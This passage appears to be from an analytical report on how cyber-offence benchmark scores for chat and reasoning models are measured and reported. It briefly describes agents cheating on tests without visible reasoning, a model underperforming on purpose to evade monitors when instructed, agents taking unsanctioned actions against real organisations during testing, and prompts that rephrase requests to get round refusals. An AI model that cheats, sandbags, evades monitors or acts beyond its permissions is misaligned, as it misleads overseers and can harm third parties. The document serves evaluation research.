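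Memorisation could favour either model when a chat model is compared with a reasoning model. Recalling an exploit may take little reasoning, and Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. A chat model trained on the solutions might therefore score higher than its skill at new problems would suggest. But reasoning models are newer, so more solutions had usually been published by the time they were trained.

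### Refusals and disabled safeguards

A model can also score low because it refuses tasks. In AISI's study of 6,390 attempts, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Kirgis and colleagues also describe "soft refusals", in which a model stops engaging with the task without explaining why. These are harder to count because they look much like giving up. AISI also found that several agents often gave up, declaring difficult tasks impossible to solve with the information they had.

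One way to correct for refusals is to leave them out of the average, as SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, did when it reported Astra's scores on biology questions. This can change scores on security tasks a lot. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused all but 11 of its *Cybench* attempts, and its score of 9.4% represents 11 successes. It therefore seems to have succeeded on every attempt it didn't refuse, and the correction would raise its score to 100%, above GPT-5.5's 94.0%. Neither 9.4% nor 100% is a good estimate of Sol's skill, because the first counts refusals as failures and the second is based on only 11 attempts, which may have been unusually easy.

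Running a model with its safeguards off gives a better estimate of what it can do. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI disables some safety filters to test what a model could do, including in a cyberattack. OpenAI likewise ran Astra on ExploitBench without production safeguards. The public version refuses to write even demonstration exploits, so an ordinary customer would presumably get a far lower score.

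Results without safeguards apply to people with approved access, anyone who steals the model, and attackers who get past its protections. Results with safeguards on apply to someone who makes an ordinary request and accepts the answer, but they may not show what a persistent attacker can get by rephrasing a request until it works. On OpenAI's set of cyber prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%.

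With safeguards on, the more capable model could therefore score lower. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber protections with every launch since February 2026, so a chart of its models tested this way would understate their progress. Comparing an old chat model that has few safeguards with a new reasoning model that has many could also understate the gap in skill.

Evaluators also need a rule for handling refusals by other companies' models, and OpenAI used three different rules in its results for Astra. It left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because they refused most of the questions, so they have no scores there. In a health test, it had Claude Opus 5 answer when the provider refused a request to Fable 5.1, so the score reflects both models. On ExploitGym, the scores listed under Fable's name come from Mythos, a product that Fable's ordinary users don't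 have and that OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

Disabling safeguards carries risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

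### Broken tasks and failed runs

Some tasks are impossible because the evaluator made a mistake. AISI misconfigured one such task in its cheating study, and the agent tried so persistently to get round the problem that it set off a security alert. A zero on such a task provides no evidence about the model's skill.

If every model scores zero on the same broken tasks, their ranking stays the same but the gap between them shrinks. For example, suppose a reasoning model solves 60% of working tasks and a chat model solves 40%. If 10 of the benchmark's 50 tasks are broken, they score 48% and 32% overall, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Faults can also make a task easier, as they did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

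A benchmark's scores may be wrong because its grader is faulty. In SEC-bench Pro, agents have to find flaws in software such as V8, and the public grader uses fixed rules to check that a submission triggers the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the grader was not accurate enough, which limited how high agents could score. It used another AI agent to investigate the cause of each crash, which avoids the errors of the fixed rules, but this agent may misjudge some crashes.

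Long runs give equipment more time to fail. If a fault has a 1% chance of ending a run in each hour, a 40-hour attempt has a 33% chance of being cut short. A chat model answering a quiz question in seconds faces almost no such risk. Scoring interrupted runs as failures therefore tends to understate the ability of models that work for longer.

Something like this may have happened to Gemini 3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. In a second experiment, Lee and Brumley had the scaffold send the agent extra prompts, such as telling it to continue after it had stopped. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached the stage of building exploit components inside V8 on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini did so on 8 instead of 16. Lee and Brumley conclude that the prompts hurt Gemini, but runs ending early because the connection to the model failed also became about three times as common.

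The number of flaws on which Gemini at least reached the faulty code fell from 40 to 29. Reaching that code mostly requires reading the repair, which every agent receives, so interrupted runs are a more likely explanation for the drop than bad advice. There was also more time for something to go wrong in Gemini's runs, because in the main test it took about seven times as long as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reach the faulty code, in a similar number of turns.

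Evaluators can repeat interrupted runs, but they should decide when to do so before they see the scores. Dropping those runs instead could inflate a model's score, because runs that last long enough to hit a fault are often ones in which the agent was struggling.

### Limits of reading the record

Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts were as long as a novel. People can't read them all, so evaluators use other models to search them. These scanners make mistakes, and *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends designing and validating them in repeated rounds. A scanner that works well on one model's transcripts may still do badly on another's, so evaluators should check samples from each model by hand.

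How accurate a scanner needs to be depends on its purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of looking for agents that delete a database. Such cases are rare and a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, so the scanner should flag anything suspicious. Comparing how often two models cheat requires more accuracy. If the scanner misses more cases or raises more false alarms for one model than for the other, their cheating rates could appear to differ when they don't.

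The record may also lack the reasoning behind an action. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 decides when to reason in writing, and The Decoder reports that it wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the written reasoning contained no sign of the cheating. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A chat model leaves no separate reasoning, so a monitor that relies on reasoning would probably miss more of its cheating.

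Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on a test on purpose without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so without being instructed, but it means an ordinary-looking failure in the record is no longer proof that a model tried its best. Similarly, if a model submits the right exploit on its first attempt with little written reasoning, a reader may not be able to tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it.

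## How developers and evaluators report their results

Most readers see only the published report, not the run records, so they can compare two models only if the evaluator reported the conditions of each test. Many evaluators leave out the most important conditions.

### An audit of disclosed limits

McFadyen and colleagues found that 69% of the published sources they reviewed omit token budgets and 56% omit the number of attempts per task. In the paper's appendix, they also report that time limits are missing from 77% of the sources, and turn caps and cost caps from 93% each. The caption gives the number of sources as both 61 and 60. The table has 60 entries, and using 60 instead of 61 changes no percentage by more than about 2 points. Seven documents appear twice because they report results on two benchmarks.

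Only 24 of the 60 entries state any limit on tokens, turns, time or cost. This count is a fairer measure than the separate percentages, which make reporting look worse than it is. An evaluator who caps tokens doesn't also need to cap turns, and a turn cap would mean little on a test such as HealthBench, where the model has no tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, 17 of the 20 entries state no limit, and most of those are companies' posts about their own products.

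Sources that state a limit use different units. To compare them, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached each published limit. The turn caps for SWE-Bench Pro range from 50 to 250, a fivefold difference, but the token counts ranged from 473,000 to about 16 million, a 34-fold difference, presumably because an agent rereads its growing history at every turn.

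Only six entries concern security, all from AISI or from AISI and Irregular together. Unlike AISI's two posts from 2024, all four entries from 2026 give the number of attempts, and three give a token budget. AISI's reporting has therefore improved, but the audit provides almost no evidence about how developers report cyber tests.

The audit also contains at least one mistake. It lists a $60 cost cap for AISI's post on larger budgets, but the cap was 50 million tokens, and AISI mentioned $60 only as an amount that no run had reached.

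### What recent reports disclose about cyber tests

Developers publish many of their cyber results in system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 each cover several benchmarks and include results from outside testers. The table compares these cards with two reports by Irregular, one on Astra and the other titled *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, and with the capture-the-flag data in McFadyen and colleagues' paper. A dash means the written description of the test does not give the information.

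| Test | Reasoning effort | Scaffold | Tools and internet | Budget | Attempts per task | Scoring rule | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra: ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Several levels | — | Debugging tools; internet — | — | 5 | Capabilities shown in any of five attempts | Off |
| OpenAI, Astra: ExploitGym, 869 flaws | — | — | Offline | Token cap of unstated size, no time cap | — | Share exploited as intended, by output tokens | Off |
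| Anthropic, Opus 5: ExploitBench, 41 flaws | — | The benchmark's own | Internet — | 300 turns, 12 hours | 5 | Average per attempt; also three attempts combined | Off |
| Anthropic, Opus 5: ExploitGym, 869 flaws | — | — | Internet — | 2 or 6 hours | — | Number exploited as intended | Off |
| Anthropic, Opus 5: CyScenarioBench, 9 scenarios | — | — | — | — | — | Average success rate | Off |
| AISI in Anthropic's card, Opus 5: three cyber ranges | — | — | — | 100 million tokens | 10 on one range | Steps completed and full solves | — |
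| Irregular, Astra: CyScenarioBench, 10 scenarios | — | — | No internet | — | — | Average success rate | — |
| Irregular, GPT-5.4: CyScenarioBench and single skills | — | — | — | — | — | Described in words | — |
| McFadyen and colleagues, ten models: 71 capture-the-flag tasks | — | Simple loop with context compaction | — | 50 million tokens | 5 | Flag found | — |

Almost every row omits reasoning effort, although it matters greatly for comparing chat models with reasoning models. Anthropic mentions using higher effort settings on ExploitBench but doesn't say which setting produced each score. McFadyen and colleagues report their settings more precisely, for an experiment outside security. They ran OpenAI's models at "high" and Anthropic's at "xhigh", with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per response. Reporting the token limit is useful because one developer's "high" may not match another's.

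A reasoning model may be tested with its reasoning switched off. According to *Section 3*, an independent summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its cyber benchmarks with thinking off and instead gave the model a "think" tool that let it write out reasoning between steps. The results therefore shouldn't be grouped with those of a chat model or a reasoning model in its normal mode. Someone who saw only the scores would probably assume the model had run in its normal reasoning mode.

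The safeguards column is also uncertain. OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without production safeguards, but its *Path to Astra* attributes Astra's results to Daybreak Blue access, part of a scheme for defensive security work. If that scheme keeps some of those safeguards, the two descriptions refer to different set-ups.

Irregular's report on GPT-5.4 contains no scores. It describes "strong performance" on single skills, clear improvement over GPT-5.2 on longer scenarios, and weaker results when a task requires consistent reasoning over a long sequence. Readers can tell which kinds of task the model does worse on, but not how much it improved on GPT-5.2 or how it compares with other models.

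Irregular's report on Astra is much more useful because it gives success rates for two models on the same version of the benchmark. However, it omits the number of challenges at each difficulty level. OpenAI's card shows that the Elite level, where both models scored zero, had only seven. A model that fails all seven could still have a true success rate as high as 41%, so the zeros are weak evidence that Astra can't solve challenges at that level.

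There is less evidence about Google's reporting. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro but often withheld the results. He found the same fault, less often, in Anthropic's far longer card for Opus 4.5. McFadyen and colleagues found in their audit that Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives no limits or number of attempts for its TerminalBench score. Neither source deals specifically with cyber results.

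### Scores that look comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic both report ExploitBench scores. OpenAI's comparison table lists 100.0% for Astra and a 70% figure that matches Anthropic's score for Opus 5. Both companies used all 41 flaws in the benchmark, and the scores are the share of 16 capabilities that a model demonstrated.

The companies calculated that share differently. OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw, while Anthropic combined three chosen at random from five. OpenAI also gave full marks for a flaw if any attempt ran the attacker's own code. Anthropic's 70% comes from runs in which the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. OpenAI doesn't state whether it did the same.

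Anthropic publishes enough data to estimate the effect of extra attempts. In the runs with prompts to continue, Opus 5 demonstrated an average of 10.14 of the 16 capabilities per attempt (63%). Combining three attempts raised this to 70%. Each additional attempt usually adds less than the one before, so a fourth and fifth would probably raise the score to 77% at most, which would still leave Opus 5 more than 20 points behind Astra.

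OpenAI's full-marks rule might reduce the lead further, and the companies may have allowed different budgets. The higher score would probably still be higher under a common scoring rule, but the 30-point gap is not a reliable measure of the difference between the models. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had memorized some of the old flaws, and a common scoring rule would not correct for that.

ExploitGym results are harder to compare because Anthropic stopped each attempt after two or six hours, while OpenAI set no time limit and capped tokens instead. A reader would need each model's speed to convert one limit into the other. The companies also had AI judges check that each exploit used the intended flaw. Anthropic had every model judge its own exploits, so a lenient model could raise its own score.

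On CyScenarioBench, Astra averaged 59% over Irregular's ten scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5 averaged 47.0% over the nine that Anthropic ran. If those nine are among the ten, Astra's average over them must be between 54% (if it always solved the scenario Anthropic didn't run) and 66% (if it never did), so the missing scenario can't account for Astra's lead.

The same calculation can't settle the order of two weaker models, Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Sol's 27% over ten scenarios could be anything from 19% to 30% over nine. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.4% over nine, so which model did better depends on which scenario Anthropic left out. Neither report gives the budget, the scaffold or the number of attempts, so even Astra's lead over Mythos 5 could partly reflect a more generous set-up.

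*Cybench* has the same problem with subsets. Anthropic ran only 35 of Zhang and colleagues' 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved all 35 every time. Depending on the five missing tasks, each model's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 87.5% to 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% in *Beyond Success Rate*, on 39 of the tasks and with a dollar cap. That score falls within the same range, so readers can't rank GPT-5.5 against the two Claude models from these figures.

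### Choosing a measure to suit the question

An average success rate per attempt measures how reliable a model is, but it depends on how success is defined. In Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 built a complete exploit in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 88.4%. Counting partial progress as success raises the rates to 87.2% and 90.0%, which narrows the gap between the models from 36 points to less than 3.

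A score that combines several attempts suits users who can retry freely. OpenAI reports both single-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, the test with compiled programs. Four attempts instead of one raised Astra's score from 88.0% to 99.2% and Sol's from 55.9% to 68.7%. Publishing both scores makes it easier to compare the results with another developer's.

The precision of these scores is harder to judge because SRE-Bench's 262 tasks are versions of only 19 programs. If the tasks were independent, Sol's single-attempt score would have a standard error of about 3 points. If a model always solved either every version of a program or none, the standard error would be about 11 points. The actual standard error is probably between the two, but only the evaluator has the results needed to calculate it.

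Evaluators can also score a single attempt generously. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted an attempt as successful if any of them was correct. When they rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of their non-security benchmarks. Some agents had found a correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting any correct submission is reasonable when the user can test each answer, as with a flag or an exploit. In an incident investigation, the analyst may have no way to check the answers, so usually only the last one matters.

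Plotting success against computing budget lets readers see the results for different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's 2026 safety report on its model Muse Spark as further evidence that cybersecurity scores can rise with more computing. Curves from different evaluators may not be directly comparable, however, because evaluators count tokens differently. OpenAI plots ExploitGym results against output tokens alone, while McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens. Since agents often read far more than they write, a run that OpenAI plots at 1 million tokens could use many times that number by McFadyen and colleagues' count.

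Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming that both models had the same price per token. The estimate is therefore a comparison of token use. It is useful for judging efficiency, but a customer would have to adjust it for the actual prices.

The best evidence of how much a new model improves on an old one comes from running both under the same conditions. Irregular did this with Astra and Sol, and AISI has done it with models from different companies. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's average success rates on expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. The first two rates are so close that readers would need margins of error to rank those models.

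The scores for the two models being compared should come from the same report. OpenAI slightly changed how it scores ExploitBench between the system cards for Sol and Astra, which raised scores a little. Comparing Sol's score from its own card with Astra's from the newer one would therefore mix improvement in the model with the effect of the scoring change. OpenAI also warns that the comparison figures it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models.

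None of these paired runs includes a chat model, and developers are abandoning the benchmarks that might have allowed an indirect comparison. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covered *Cybench* and several categories of capture-the-flag task. Anthropic still included CyberGym in the Claude Sonnet 5 card but dropped it from the Opus 5 card because the best models were close to a perfect score. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench for the same reason.

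This makes sense for measuring new models, but it means that old chat models and new reasoning models have scores on different tests. A developer could connect the two sets of scores by running one old chat model on a new benchmark that gives partial credit. ExploitBench might work because it can measure models far below the best. In Anthropic's runs, Claude Sonnet 5 never built a complete exploit but demonstrated an average of 4.18 of the benchmark's 16 capabilities. An old chat model might still score close to zero, in which case a capture-the-flag set with a wider range of difficulty would be a better choice.

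### Recommendations and objections

Besides comparing generations of models at matched budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success over a range of budgets. They also ask evaluators to treat the rules on submissions, feedback and attempts as part of the test, and to justify those rules by the use the test is meant to represent. Where possible, they want evaluators to separate gains in reach, reliability and efficiency. In their joint study, AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time.

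The simpler request would prevent many bad comparisons, but not all of them. As ExploitBench shows, two evaluators can use the same budget and still combine attempts differently. A budget also doesn't indicate whether the model was reasoning. McFadyen and colleagues' own paper gives the budget and attempts for its capture-the-flag data, but not the reasoning effort or safeguards for those runs.

The cost of testing every model with a large token budget is a serious obstacle, especially for a small research group. An evaluator who can afford only 1 million tokens per attempt can still report that limit, and the share of failures that reached it, at no extra cost.

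Evaluators who keep their tasks private can still describe the set-up. Anthropic, for example, names the nine CyScenarioBench scenarios it ran, which reveals very little about the tasks but lets anyone with access to the benchmark run the same ones. When tasks are private, outsiders must trust the evaluator's claims about difficulty and grading. Letting a second evaluator inspect a sample would reduce this reliance on trust without making the tasks public.

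OpenAI tested Astra on 22 targets in a benchmark called Sandbox Bench. All but one of the flaws involved were previously unknown, so publishing details of the attacks could be dangerous. OpenAI withholds the names of the affected software while the flaws are being repaired, but still reports that Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one, with a breakdown by type of target.

OpenAI reported its expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system in a similar way. It withheld the product names and the workings of the exploits but described the set-up in some detail. Astra ran in the Codex scaffold at "Ultra" reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Human experts supervised it without giving it ideas. The first browser exploit took 29 hours, and the experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the product's usual protections. Astra needed another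 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. OpenAI's account doesn't include a token count or cost.

Evaluators might have more reason to withhold a scaffold than a token budget. Knowing that an evaluator allowed 50 million tokens would help an attacker very little, but a detailed scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking could be directly useful. The evaluator could share such a scaffold only with other evaluators and publish a second score from a simple, public scaffold, which would also help readers compare the model with others.

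### What a comparison needs

For a reader to compare a chat model with a reasoning model, a report should state:

- the exact version of each model, its reasoning effort and any limit on reasoning tokens, and whether a prompt or tool made the chat model reason in writing
- the version of the benchmark, the tasks in the test and the reason for any omissions
- the scaffold, how it handles long histories, and how much work went into adapting it to each model
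- the tools, internet access and information available at the start
- every limit on tokens, turns, time and cost, which tokens count, and how many failed attempts reached each limit
- the number of attempts per task and submissions per attempt, and any feedback the agent received
- the scoring rule, including partial credit, combined attempts and the type of grader
- the safeguards in place, the number of refusals, and the treatment of cheating and interrupted runs
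- the results for each task, or at least the number of tasks and a margin of error that accounts for related tasks
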